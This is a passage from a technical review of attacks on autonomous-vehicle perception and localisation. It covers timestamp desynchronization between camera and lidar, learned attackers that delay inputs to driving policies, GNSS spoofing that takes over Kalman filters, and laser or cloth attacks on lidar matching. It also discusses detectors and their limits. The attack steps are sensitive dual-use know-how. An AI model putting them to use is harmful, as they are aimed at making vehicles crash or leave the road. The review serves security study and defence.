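where t₁ is the picture's timestamp, t₂ the scan's, and τ a tolerance that the designer chooses, such as 0.1 seconds. It never compares what is in the picture with what is in the scan.

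The network needs a picture and a scan of the same moment, so the quantity that matters is the gap between the capture times,

|u₁ − u₂|

If each timestamp is the capture time plus some error, t = u + e, then

u₁ − u₂ = (t₁ − t₂) − (e₁ − e₂)

and the tolerance limits only the first bracket on the right. Suppose a camera takes pictures at 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds and a lidar finishes a scan 5 milliseconds after each. An attacker adds 100 milliseconds to the lidar's timestamps. The scan from 105 now carries the time 205, so the software pairs it with the picture from 200. The reported gap is 5 milliseconds, exactly as before, but the scan is 95 milliseconds older than the picture. A stricter tolerance would not help, because the reported gap is as small as in normal operation.

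Some sensor fusion software is meant to combine data captured at different times. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) considers software that averages the boxes from two successive pictures, taken 100 milliseconds apart, and combines the result with one lidar scan. Any single reference time is at least 50 milliseconds from one of the pictures, so a definition based on such a time gives a misalignment of at least 50 milliseconds even when the system works perfectly. The paper instead lets the designer specify how the capture times should be related. If the scan, taken at s, should fall midway between pictures taken at p₁ and p₂, the misalignment is s − (p₁ + p₂)/2. A delay shared by all the sensors does not affect this measure, though it does change the age of the data, meaning the time between capture and use.

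### Three assumptions and three ways to break them

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, identified the assumptions behind pairing camera images with lidar scans and devised an attack on each. In these attacks, called DejaVu, the attacker interferes only with the timestamps and leaves the images and scans unchanged.

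| What the pairing assumes | How an attacker breaks it | Where the team tried it |
|---|---|---|
| All clocks on the vehicle's network agree | becomes the master clock, or delays the real master's messages | Ethernet testbed |
| Each sensor's computer writes correct timestamps | takes over that computer and changes the timestamps | Ethernet testbed |
| Messages are fresh and come from the sensor they name | resends old scans with new timestamps under the sensor's name | driving simulator |

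All three attacks require access to the vehicle's internal network. An attacker might get it through the diagnostic port, a flaw in the entertainment or update software, or a part tampered with before assembly.

The testbed consisted of four Raspberry Pi computers and an automotive Ethernet switch. One computer replayed camera images from KITTI, a public collection of drives around Karlsruhe, another replayed the matching lidar scans, and a third paired the images and scans with a tolerance of 0.1 seconds. The fourth, which handled no sensor data, became the master clock by announcing the best values and then set the time back by 0.2 seconds every 0.22 seconds.

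The false master shifted the clocks of both sensors, but the errors e₁ and e₂ did not cancel because the two computers corrected their clocks and resumed sending at slightly different moments. Scans and pictures from different moments then received close timestamps, and the software accepted them as pairs. The true time gap between paired scans and pictures stayed within 0.1 seconds before the attack and spiked above that during the five-second attack.

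A simple count of incoming messages would reveal the attack in this form. According to the paper, ROS 2 does not let a program send a message with an earlier timestamp than its last one, so each step back in time stops sensor messages for about 0.2 seconds. The attack makes such a step every 0.22 seconds. The attacker can choose smaller steps, but they cause a smaller misalignment. If the vehicle's master clock is fixed in advance, the attacker would have to delay or alter that clock's messages.

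In the attack on the sensor's own computer, the team added five seconds to the timestamps of eleven consecutive lidar scans. The scans still arrived on time, but the software paired them with the wrong camera images.

### What one late frame does to detection

Shahriar and colleagues shifted one sensor's recordings by whole frames to test how wrongly paired sensor data affects perception in trained networks.

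A detection network draws a three-dimensional box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it matches a labelled box closely enough. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over several classes of object, though the DejaVu paper also calls the score for a single class mAP.

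The team tested MVXNet and BEVFusion on the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes, respectively. MVXNet combines camera and lidar data early, close to the raw measurements, while BEVFusion converts both into a common view from above. The nuScenes drives were recorded in Boston and Singapore.

| Network | Object | mAP without delay | mAP with lidar one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | car | 84.1 | 9.7 |
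| MVXNet | pedestrian | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet | cyclist | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion | car | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion | pedestrian | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion | motorcycle | 75.9 | 46.6 |

A late camera made almost no difference to MVXNet, even at a delay of five frames, but it lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by 7.4 per cent. When both sensors were late, MVXNet did about as badly as with a late lidar alone. BEVFusion did much worse, and a delay of one frame on both sensors reduced its score for cars to 9.6.

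### How much of the fall comes from the scoring

A car whose score falls from 84.1 to 9.7 sounds almost blind, but part of the fall may come from the way the score treats small shifts. The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union, the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. Take a car 4.5 metres long whose position relative to the sensor changes by 15 metres a second. In 0.1 seconds it moves 1.5 metres, so a box drawn from a scan of that age lies 1.5 metres behind the car. The old and new boxes share 3 metres of length and together cover 6, so the overlap is 0.5. For a car of length L and a shift d along its length, the overlap is

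(L − d) / (L + d)

With an overlap threshold of 0.5, an otherwise correct box fails once it is shifted by 1.5 metres. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, it fails at 0.8 metres, which takes a relative speed of only 8 metres a second. Some benchmarks use the distance between box centres instead, with much the same effect. Average precision is therefore liable to collapse once most boxes are slightly too far behind, even if the network has found every car. A box 1.5 metres out of place and a box that is absent both count as misses, although the misplaced box is much more useful to a planner that needs to brake.

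The DejaVu paper does not state its thresholds. At 0.7, late positions alone could explain much of MVXNet's fall. At 0.5 they would explain less, because few cars in a city, other than oncoming ones, move at more than 15 metres a second relative to the sensor. In the paper's pictures with lidar five frames late, many boxes slide back towards the objects' earlier positions and some objects have no box. Scoring the same output against the labels from the moment of the lidar scan could separate these two errors. If the score recovered, the fall would be due to late positions rather than missed objects. Shahriar and colleagues do not report such a test.

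This explanation doesn't easily account for the pedestrian scores, which fell less than those for cars. A pedestrian's box is less than a metre long, so a given shift affects it far more than a car's. The recording vehicles were probably moving slowly or standing still where most pedestrians were, but the paper doesn't break its results down by speed.

The length of a frame matters just as much, and it differs between the two collections. KITTI's lidar runs at about 10 scans a second, so a frame lasts about 0.1 seconds. The nuScenes lidar runs at 20 scans a second, but people labelled the scenes only twice a second. A nuScenes frame could therefore last 0.05 or 0.5 seconds, and the paper does not specify which. At 15 metres a second, the car in the example would shift by 0.75 metres in 0.05 seconds, leaving an overlap of 0.71, and by 7.5 metres in 0.5 seconds, leaving no overlap.

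BEVFusion's results fit the longer interval better. Its scores fell sharply with the first frame of lidar delay and then stayed about level, which would be expected if most of the traffic had moved too far in one frame to match the labels. The result with both sensors late also supports the longer interval. A camera image and a lidar scan that are equally late still match each other, so the network should detect objects as well as before, but in their earlier positions. The fall from 88.8 to 9.6 under those conditions is therefore mostly due to the age of the data. A comparison with MVXNet's result should not assume that both networks received data of the same age.

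### Which designs tolerate a late sensor

*Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, by Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025), is clearer about timing and scoring. It used KITTI recordings at five frames a second, so each frame of delay was 200 milliseconds, and it required an overlap above 0.5. It compared four networks that combine their sensors at different stages, in four short scenes: urban traffic, a left turn, a highway and a residential street. The table shows recall, with the lowest and highest values across the scenes.

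| Network | Where it combines the sensors | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | Lidar 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | raw data | 0.83–0.97 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.66–0.94 |
| EPNet | features computed from each sensor | 0.89–0.96 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.02–0.23 |
| CLOCs | finished proposals from each sensor | 0.84–0.98 | 0.00–0.22 | 0.00–0.20 |
| Frustum ConvNet | picture first, then part of the scan | 0.57–0.93 | 0.00–0.21 | 0.03–0.21 |

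The camera columns help with the question about scoring, because they show that in some designs the mismatch between sensors itself destroys detection. In CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet, a late camera did about as much harm as a late lidar. The current scan still contained the correct positions, so old positions cannot explain that loss. CLOCs combines objects detected separately in the picture and the scan, so an old picture leaves it with two sets of proposals that no longer match. Frustum ConvNet searches the scan only where it has found something in the picture, so an old picture makes it search the wrong part of the scan.

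Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that combining raw data makes a network more robust, because it can use whichever sensor is still good. The DejaVu results are evidence against this as a general rule, since MVXNet also combines its data early and its performance collapsed with a delay of one frame. VirConv-L also did surprisingly well, keeping a recall of 0.92 in the residential scene with lidar 1.6 seconds late. Even at 20 kilometres an hour the vehicle covers nine metres in that time, so the scan showed every parked car in the wrong place, and the network must have taken the current positions from the camera data. The study does not examine how the images could have supplied such accurate distances, and until this is explained the result is only weak support for a design rule.

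Longer delays did not always do more harm. In the highway scene, EPNet's recall with a late camera fell to 0.55 at 400 milliseconds but rose to 0.79 at 1.6 seconds, because by then another car had reached the first car's earlier position. Both sensors reported a car there, though not the same one, and a network that processes each pair of inputs separately cannot detect the mismatch.

The studies are more consistent in finding that lidar matters more than cameras for detection. *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that detection was moderately robust to misaligned camera images but much more sensitive to misaligned lidar. This is plausible, since lidar measures distance directly and a predicted box must be in the right place to count as a correct detection.

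Delays also arise without any attacker, from busy networks and slow processing. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Zoox, describes a network that receives each lidar and radar point with its time offset from the camera picture, which the pairing software normally discards. The network can then learn to allow for the difference. But the offset is calculated from timestamps, so if an attacker has forged one of them, the network receives a wrong offset and has no other way to work out the right one.

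### A tracker that depends on the camera

Unlike a detector, a tracker has to recognise that the car in this frame is the same one as in the last, and the texture and colour in a picture may be more useful for that than exact distances. Shahriar and colleagues tested MMF-JDT, a network that detects and tracks objects at the same time, on KITTI. They scored it mainly with multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed objects, false detections and swapped identities) to labelled objects.

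In tracking, camera delays mattered most. Delaying the camera by three frames, about 0.3 seconds, lowered multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) for cars by 73 per cent, and the number of swapped identities rose steeply with the delay. When the team delayed both sensors by the same five frames, MOTA fell by only 1.4 per cent. It fell by 60.5 per cent when they delayed each sensor's frames separately, by a random amount of up to five frames. Random delays put frames in the wrong order, and a tracker relies on that order to follow objects.

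The small loss under an equal, constant delay shows that the tracker works well when its inputs match and arrive in sequence. Such a delay may still be unsafe, because a vehicle in traffic has to react to where other vehicles are now. Five frames are about half a second, in which a vehicle at 10 metres a second covers 5 metres. A score that compared the tracks with the cars' current positions should have fallen sharply, so this one probably depended little on how old the data was. BEVFusion lost nearly nine tenths of its score for cars when both sensors were one frame late.

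### From late data to collisions

Lower scores on recorded drives do not necessarily mean that a vehicle would crash, because the planner may brake in time or a later frame may correct the error. The third DejaVu experiment therefore ran Autoware, an open-source driving system used by companies and public trial programmes, in a simulated district of Tokyo. The attacker's program impersonated the vehicle's three lidars. It monitored their scans, used the rate of ten per second to predict when the next was due, and sent an old scan with a new timestamp just before then.

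In one drive the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another it braked hard for a car that had already passed. The old scans also disrupted the software that locates the vehicle by lidar, and the vehicle drove into a kerb. These are single demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report a collision rate or how old the scans were. They also differ slightly from the experiments with MVXNet and BEVFusion. This version of Autoware detects objects mainly by lidar, so the collision with the truck came from stale data rather than from a mismatch between image and scan.

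Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. They did not test a real vehicle, where sensor noise and delays in braking and steering would also affect the results. The attacker needs access to the network and detailed knowledge of both it and the sensors, and would risk discovery while first exploring the system. Ordinary variation in network delays would make precise timing harder. The recordings also have lower frame rates than many working systems, so a one-frame delay would be shorter in those systems.

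In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) measured collision rates, again in simulation, for driving policies that learned by trial and error. (They describe DejaVu as a study without driving consequences, but its current version includes them.) Each policy is a neural network that receives a camera image and a list of numbers, such as the vehicle's speed and planned route, and outputs steering and throttle. The attacker is a second learned system. At each step, it receives the policy's inputs and intended action, along with the number of attacks it has left, and chooses whether to attack and which input to delay. An attack replaces that input with the one from ten steps earlier. The attacker's training rewarded only collisions.

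Choosing the moment matters because a delayed input does no harm while nothing changes. For a small disturbance, the change in the policy's action is approximately

Δa ≈ J · (zₜ₋ₙ − zₜ)

where zₜ is the policy's internal summary of the input now, zₜ₋ₙ the summary from n steps ago, and J a measure of how strongly the action depends on that input. A good moment to attack is one at which the input is changing fast and the policy is sensitive to it.

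The tests took place in one simulated town with dense traffic and clear weather. Each drive lasted at most 50 steps, with at most 30 attacks. The comparison attacks were delaying inputs at random moments and using a learned attacker to slightly change their content. The table gives the percentage of drives that ended in a collision.

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
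| None | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Random delays to one input at a time | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Random delays to both inputs | 12.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Altered content | 16.8 | 16.8 | 32.2 | 2 |
| STA | 35.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 62 |

PPO and SAC are standard training algorithms. Against the PPO policy, the trained attacker caused more than twice as many collisions as any other method, while random delays to one input caused no more than ordinary driving did. This is good evidence that timing matters. Against the SAC policy, the attacker's advantage was only 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 250 drives per method. The DARRL result is hard to interpret because DARRL is designed to make policies robust to altered inputs, but Xiong and Chang trained all three policies only on clean ones.

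The attacker used an average of 24 attacks per drive on PPO. Drives lasted at most 50 steps, so roughly half or more of the policy's decisions were based on an old input. The study doesn't convert ten steps into seconds, but ten steps are a fifth of the longest drive.

The most striking result is a 62 per cent collision rate for a driving policy based on a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text together. The written instruction was fixed at the start, so the attacker could delay only the pictures. No other attack raised the collision rate above 2 per cent. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The test covers only one such policy, and the paper's variances for the number of attacks on it are almost identical to those in its PPO results. One of them is impossible, because the variance cannot be 0.31 when the average is 30.00 attacks and the limit is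 30. This looks like a copying error, which need not affect the collision rate.

### Detecting a mismatch from the content

A detector can compare what the camera and lidar recorded instead of relying on their timestamps. If the camera shows a van entering from the left, a lidar scan from the same moment should show it too. The DejaVu paper describes a simple version of this, in which a network converts each picture and each scan into a list of numbers, so that matching pictures and scans get similar lists. The detector compares each of the last three pictures with each of the last three scans, which gives nine similarity scores. A one-class support vector machine, trained only on normal driving, then flags unusual combinations of scores.

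The area under the curve (AUC) measures the detector's success as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked example a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. For constant delays the AUC was 0.968 on KITTI and 0.985 on nuScenes, and for random delays it was 0.918 and 0.881. Random delays are harder to detect because some frames happen to match anyway and the rest resemble ordinary jitter. The normal examples for training and testing came from the same collections, so these values probably overstate the performance of the detector. Shahriar and colleagues warn that it may not generalize to unfamiliar surroundings or to attackers who adapt.

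The same team developed the idea further in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector named AION. Its training penalises similarity between a picture and a scan more heavily the further apart they are in time, so the similarity should decline smoothly as the gap grows. AION arranges the recent similarities in a grid, with pictures along one side and scans along the other. It then uses dynamic time warping, a rule-based method for aligning two sequences, to find the path through the grid with the highest total. In normal driving this path is the diagonal, where each picture meets the scan of the same moment. A delayed sensor pushes the path off the diagonal or lowers its total, and either change is a reason to raise an alarm. The whole calculation takes about 3.3 milliseconds per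 frame on an older graphics card.

The team tested AION against seven patterns of delay, including frozen frames, gradual drift, short bursts and reversed order. With only one sensor under attack, its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.98. With both under attack, the paper's headline figure is an average of 0.92 "on most attacks", which leaves out two of the seven patterns. For reversed order on both sensors, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, and for the same constant delay on both, it was 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes. With all seven patterns included, the average is about 0.75.

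The constant delays in the earlier DejaVu test were much easier to detect, apparently because the two sensors had different delays. When both sensors are equally late, every image still matches its scan, and e₁ − e₂ is zero. An AUC far below 0.5 means that the attacked data look more regular than normal data, much like the generated meter readings in the power-grid studies. In a car, an extra alarm for data that match too well would also go off at red lights, because a stationary vehicle in a still scene produces the same high similarities.

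An AUC also does not measure how often a detector would disturb normal driving. At ten frames a second, a detector makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean 360 false alarms an hour. A real system would have to wait for several suspicious frames in a row, which would delay its reaction.

To catch an equal delay on both the camera and the lidar, a detector needs data from another source. Shahriar and colleagues suggest using motion sensors and signals from the vehicle's control network, but leave this to future work. If the wheel signal shows that the wheels are turning while the camera images and lidar scans both show a stationary scene, at least one source must be wrong or late. This check would still depend on knowing when the wheel signal was measured.

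## False GNSS position and the limits of sensor fusion

Adding another sensor is also the usual answer to a false GNSS position. Self-driving cars rarely steer by satellite alone, and combine the receiver's position with a lidar scan, which software matches against a stored map, and with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes that measures how the car speeds up and turns. The argument that this defeats spoofing is that the sensors work on different physical principles, so forged satellite signals don't affect the lidar or the IMU. The false position should then disagree with the other two, and the software that combines them should reject it.

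*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test this argument on software from a working robotaxi service. Sensor fusion resisted most of the attacks, but at certain moments the filter's arithmetic caused it to reject the correct sensor data and keep the false data.

### How a Kalman filter weighs a new position

Most of these systems use a Kalman filter, a rule-based method that keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement. Shen and colleagues counted 18 papers on combined localisation at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, of which 14 used a Kalman filter and one used a neural network. A 2026 survey, *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, still names a variant, the error-state Kalman filter, as a typical choice.

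Take only the car's sideways position in its lane. The filter stores an estimate x and a variance P, which is the square of the typical error in x. Between position readings it moves x along according to the IMU and increases P, because small IMU errors add up. When a GNSS position z with variance R arrives, the filter computes the gain

K = P / (P + R)

and corrects both numbers:

new x = x + K·(z − x)

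new P = (1 − K)·P

With a gain near 0 the reading changes almost nothing, and with a gain near 1 it nearly replaces the estimate. Before this correction comes the chi-squared test, a residual test like the one in power grids. The filter rejects the reading if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841

A reading passes if it lies within 1.96·√(P + R) of the estimate, where P is the variance of the estimate and R is the variance of the measurement noise. Unspoofed readings with normally distributed noise exceed this limit 5 per cent of the time. A more uncertain estimate has a larger P, which raises both the limit and the gain, so the filter accepts larger errors and follows them more closely.

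The table shows this calculation for a GNSS variance of 0.01 m², which means a typical error of 10 centimetres. In both columns, the estimate starts out correct and the attacker sends the largest deviation that still passes.

| | Low state variance | High state variance |
|---|---|---|
| State variance P before the reading | 0.01 m² | 0.09 m² |
| Largest deviation that passes | 0.28 m | 0.62 m |
| Gain | 0.5 | 0.9 |
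| Resulting error in the estimate | 0.14 m | 0.56 m |
| State variance P after the reading | 0.005 m² | 0.009 m² |
| Limit for a lidar position with variance 0.01 m² | 0.24 m | 0.27 m |

The last row determines whether the filter accepts an unspoofed lidar position. In the low-variance case, that position lies 0.14 metres from the estimate, so it passes the test and moves the estimate back towards the true position. Five such lidar positions reduce the error to about 4 centimetres. In the high-variance case, the unspoofed position lies 0.56 metres away, which is twice the limit, so the filter rejects it as an outlier. A less precise lidar wouldn't help much. With a lidar variance of 0.09 m², the position would pass, but the gain would be only 0.09, so it would correct the estimate by just 5 centimetres.

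Unlike this sketch, a real filter also tracks velocity and orientation, and its variance grows again between readings. But it has the same weakness. It checks every sensor against one shared estimate, and an accepted false reading both shifts that estimate and lowers its variance.

### How false GNSS takes over the filter

Shen and colleagues tested the localisation software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which combines GNSS, lidar and IMU in a Kalman filter with a chi-squared test. Its reported accuracy was 5.4 centimetres. The attack aims to move the car sideways. They calculated from common road and vehicle widths that a deviation of 0.895 metres takes a car off a local road and 2.405 metres takes it into the oncoming lane. On a highway, the figures are 1.945 and 2.855 metres. The car moves in the opposite direction to the false estimate. If the filter places it a metre to the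 right of the lane's centre, the steering moves it a metre to the left.

The team first used a four-minute recording of a real drive in Sunnyvale, California, to look for the largest deviation that false positions could cause in ten seconds. Apollo receives one GNSS position a second, so each ten-second window contained ten false ones. For each, a program tried sideways offsets of up to 10 metres and kept the one that pushed the estimate furthest. In 71 per cent of the windows, the deviation stayed below 50 centimetres. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, it never exceeded 7.6 centimetres, because five lidar positions arrived between one GNSS position and the next and corrected the error. The team calls these results upper bounds, but a search that picks one offset at a time can miss a sequence that causes a larger deviation. The results are still good evidence that fusion reduces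 the effect of most GNSS spoofing.

In 14 per cent of the windows, however, the deviation grew roughly exponentially and passed 2 metres. In the logs, the lidar positions had begun to fail the chi-squared test, which left GNSS as the only source of corrections. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It occurred mainly when the filter started with a high variance and the lidar software also reported one. The growth was probably exponential because the filter also estimates velocity. After several displaced positions, it computes a sideways velocity and moves its position estimate further in that direction, so the next false position can lie further out and still pass the test.

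An attacker outside the car cannot read the filter's variance. In FusionRipper, the team's attack based on this effect, the attacker infers it from the car's behaviour. The attacker follows the car and holds a small constant offset. If the car begins to drift in its lane, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, so the attacker rapidly increases the offset.

The team tested FusionRipper on six recordings, one from Apollo and five from a collection by the Korean university KAIST, starting the attack at every possible moment in each. When the attack could last two minutes, at least 97 per cent of attempts on every recording reached the off-road distance, and at least 91.3 per cent reached the oncoming lane. The average time to success was under 35 seconds. Each stage was much less effective alone. On the Apollo recording, the constant offset alone reached the off-road distance in 14.1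 per cent of attempts, the growing offset alone in 10.1 per cent, and random false positions in 3.7 per cent.

These success rates are somewhat inflated, because the team tried many settings on each recording and reported the best result. In a fairer test, the team chose the settings using four of the KAIST recordings and applied them to the fifth. The success rates were still high, averaging 84.2 per cent for leaving the road and 80.7 per cent for entering the oncoming lane.

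The study also assumes that the attacker can set the receiver's position with a normal reported variance and track the victim to within centimetres. Citing cost and legal limits, Shen and colleagues wrote the false positions into the recordings instead of transmitting a false signal at a moving car. When they added the car's steering response to the Apollo recording, the success rates fell only slightly, to 97.0 and 93.9 per cent. In a driving simulator, the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another.

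The KAIST recordings came without the maps that Apollo's lidar matching needs, so the team used the true position as the lidar position and gave it a typical variance. This made the attack harder, but FusionRipper still worked on all five recordings. Take-over therefore doesn't require inaccurate lidar positions, though they may help an attacker.

The part that failed was entirely rule-based, and its gain and chi-squared test followed their formulas exactly. Apollo's learned perception could not have caught the error, since it only detected obstacles while the filter estimated the car's position on the road. A learned planner that relies on such a filter receives a wrong position with a small variance. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of the whole chain, likewise states that GNSS spoofing leads to a localisation error, and possibly to the car leaving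 the road, provided that GNSS dominates the fusion.

Synced (2021), a technology news site, reported that before publication Shen's team informed 29 companies developing or testing self-driving cars. Seventeen had begun to investigate, and one had started on a fix.

### Whether the car's motion matters

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between IMU readings and take-over. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Ghost Navigator*, arguing that earlier work paid too little attention to acceleration and speed, which both enter the filter's prediction step. In their simulations without sensor noise, the gain for GNSS positions rose as the car accelerated. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a constant false offset then moved the estimate up to 16 per cent further than expected. Turning at a constant speed made little difference.

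In tests of Apollo's filter with data from a real car, the sideways deviation increased with speed. The fastest run was at 4.5 metres a second (16 kilometres an hour), so the tests do not confirm the effect at the speeds where it would matter most.

An attack that waits for acceleration or steady cruising, rather than for a drift in the lane, was more successful than FusionRipper on one of Baidu's recordings. It reached the off-road distance in 82 per cent of attempts, against 59.5 per cent for FusionRipper, and the oncoming lane in 73.5 per cent, against 45.5 per cent. It also doesn't need a car to follow the victim. FusionRipper's 59.5 per cent is far below the 98 per cent that Shen's team measured on its own Apollo recording, which shows how strongly such percentages depend on the set-up. Part of the gap may come from the position errors that Zhang's team added to both attacks. The comparison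 used simulated GPS signals, but Zhang's team also reports end-to-end trials on real autonomous vehicles.

### How independent the other sensors are

The IMU is the sensor that an outside attacker can least easily reach by radio, but it cannot check a position for long. It measures acceleration, and software has to add this up twice to get a distance. A constant error of b in the measured acceleration therefore becomes a position error of

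½·b·t²

after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, that is half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The error-state filter that Zhang and colleagues describe corrects for this by estimating the errors of the accelerometers and gyroscopes along with the car's position, velocity and orientation. It learns those errors partly from GNSS positions, so false positions can distort the correction of the IMU as well.

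Lidar matching can depend on GNSS too. Autoware, the driving system from the timestamp experiments, uses GNSS and the IMU to get a starting position, then searches from there for the best match with the map. A poor starting position can lead the search to the wrong match.

A false position also doesn't have to disagree visibly with the other sensors, because an attacker can split a large error into small ones. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) uses clustering to look for a 10-metre offset that builds up in ten 1-metre steps. Each step is still several times larger than the low-variance filter in the table would accept, so FusionRipper's early offsets are harder to find. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) argues that a device mounted on the vehicle could measure the same motion as the car's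 own IMU and keep the false positions consistent with it. This attack requires physical access to the vehicle, which most spoofing scenarios don't assume.

A detector can find small errors by adding them up. Suppose each false position is off by a fifth of the normal noise, too little to notice in a single reading. Over 400 independent readings, the errors add up to 80 times the noise of one reading, while the random part of the sum reaches only 20 times, because it grows with the square root of the number of readings. The total is then four standard deviations from zero. A monitor by Kujur and colleagues applies this principle to inertial data and can detect centimetre-level deviations in under a minute, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*. However, the filter keeps following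 the false positions, which shrinks the differences that the monitor adds up.

### Attacks on lidar map-matching

Lidar is the main check on GNSS in these cars, so errors in the lidar position also matter for spoofing. Lidar matching searches for the shift and rotation that best fit the current scan to a map or an earlier scan. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked this matching on a real ground vehicle with roadside lasers, a form of signal injection. The three matching programs they tested were all rule-based, and each produced position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a lane.

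Whether such an attack succeeds depends on the surroundings. Between buildings, a scan contains walls in every direction, and the vehicle can still determine its position from the parts that the attacker's laser can't reach. In open areas, the few useful features may all lie on one side, where a single device can hide or replace them. But Nagata and colleagues assumed a vehicle that uses lidar alone, without GNSS or an IMU, so their result shows how badly lidar positioning can fail but not how much of the error would get through a Kalman filter.

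Learned matching has a similar weakness. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three neural networks that align pairs of lidar scans by finding distinctive points. An attacker with a copy of the network can see which points contribute most and hide those places behind cloth that absorbs the lidar's infrared light. The team first simulated this attack on KITTI recordings, counting an alignment as successful if the position error was within 0.3 metres and the angle error within 0.5 degrees.

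| Network | Successful alignments without attack | Lowest rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| HRegNet | 66.3% | 52.6% |
| D3Feat | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| GeoTransformer | 94.4% | 78.9% |

The team then hung real cloth beside a road and drove past it with its own lidar vehicle. Hiding one region raised GeoTransformer's error between two scans from 0.13 to 5.95 metres, because the network estimated almost no movement although the vehicle had moved. HRegNet's error rose from 1.1 to 2.3 metres, but it already performed badly on this cheaper lidar before the attack. Each result comes from a single pair of scans, which the team selected because the network was already prone to error there. The vehicle's position in these trials came only from lidar.

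For comparison, Lao and colleagues deleted six regions from the scans that Autoware received. Its rule-based matching method divides the map into cells, describes the points in each cell by a normal distribution and needs no distinctive points. The error was 0.28 metres at one position and 0.5 metres at the next, and GNSS then gradually brought the estimate back. This recovery shows fusion working as intended when the lidar is wrong and GNSS is correct. The errors do not show that the rule-based method is more robust, since the lidar, the places and the number of deleted regions all differed. *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving*, a work-in-progress paper by Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), examines why this matching method fails.

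Training on attacked scans can make learned matching more robust. When Lao's team added up to 1,000 such scans to the training data, all three networks recovered most of their former accuracy under the same kind of attack. According to the paper, however, self-driving platforms do not yet use deep learning for localisation.

### Drones and navigation by camera

A false GNSS position can send a drone to the wrong place even if its neural network receives genuine images and steers correctly for the direction it is given. For example, a network might steer around obstacles towards a target 100 metres to the north, using a direction that the drone computes from its GNSS position. If that position is 20 metres too far east, the drone avoids every obstacle but arrives 20 metres west of the target.

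The evidence for drones is much weaker than for cars. Besides Apollo's filter, Shen and colleagues attacked an open-source filter written for drones at ETH Zurich, and FusionRipper succeeded every time. But random false positions also reached the off-road distance in 95.9 per cent of attempts. The data came from a car, and the filter's error on that recording was more than a metre even without an attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about drones in flight.

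Where jamming or spoofing makes GNSS useless, a drone can navigate by camera instead. Visual odometry estimates movement from the way the scene shifts between pictures, and visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) also builds a map of landmarks as it goes. Neither takes a satellite signal as input, so false GNSS can't affect them directly. But small errors accumulate over a long route, as Aldeen and colleagues explain. Poor light, fog, rain, motion blur and surfaces without texture make the errors worse. Comparing the pictures with a stored map avoids the accumulation, but such maps are expensive to keep up to date, and a change of season or weather can spoil the match.

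Many designs would therefore use GNSS to correct the camera's drift whenever a signal is available. This brings back the original problem, because the drone has to decide whether the returning signal is genuine when its own position may be off by many metres. A false position within that range looks like a valid correction. In the Kalman filter, P has grown during the outage, so both the limit and the gain are at their highest.

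Cameras can also give a false position. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, another work-in-progress paper, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) examine how a false position affects the behaviour of the whole drone.

### Comparing manoeuvres instead of positions

A different kind of check compares the car's movements across sensors instead of its exact coordinates. If successive GNSS positions show a left turn while the camera and gyroscope register a right turn, at least one of them is wrong. This check needs no special antenna and, unlike many learned spoofing detectors, doesn't analyse the radio signal.

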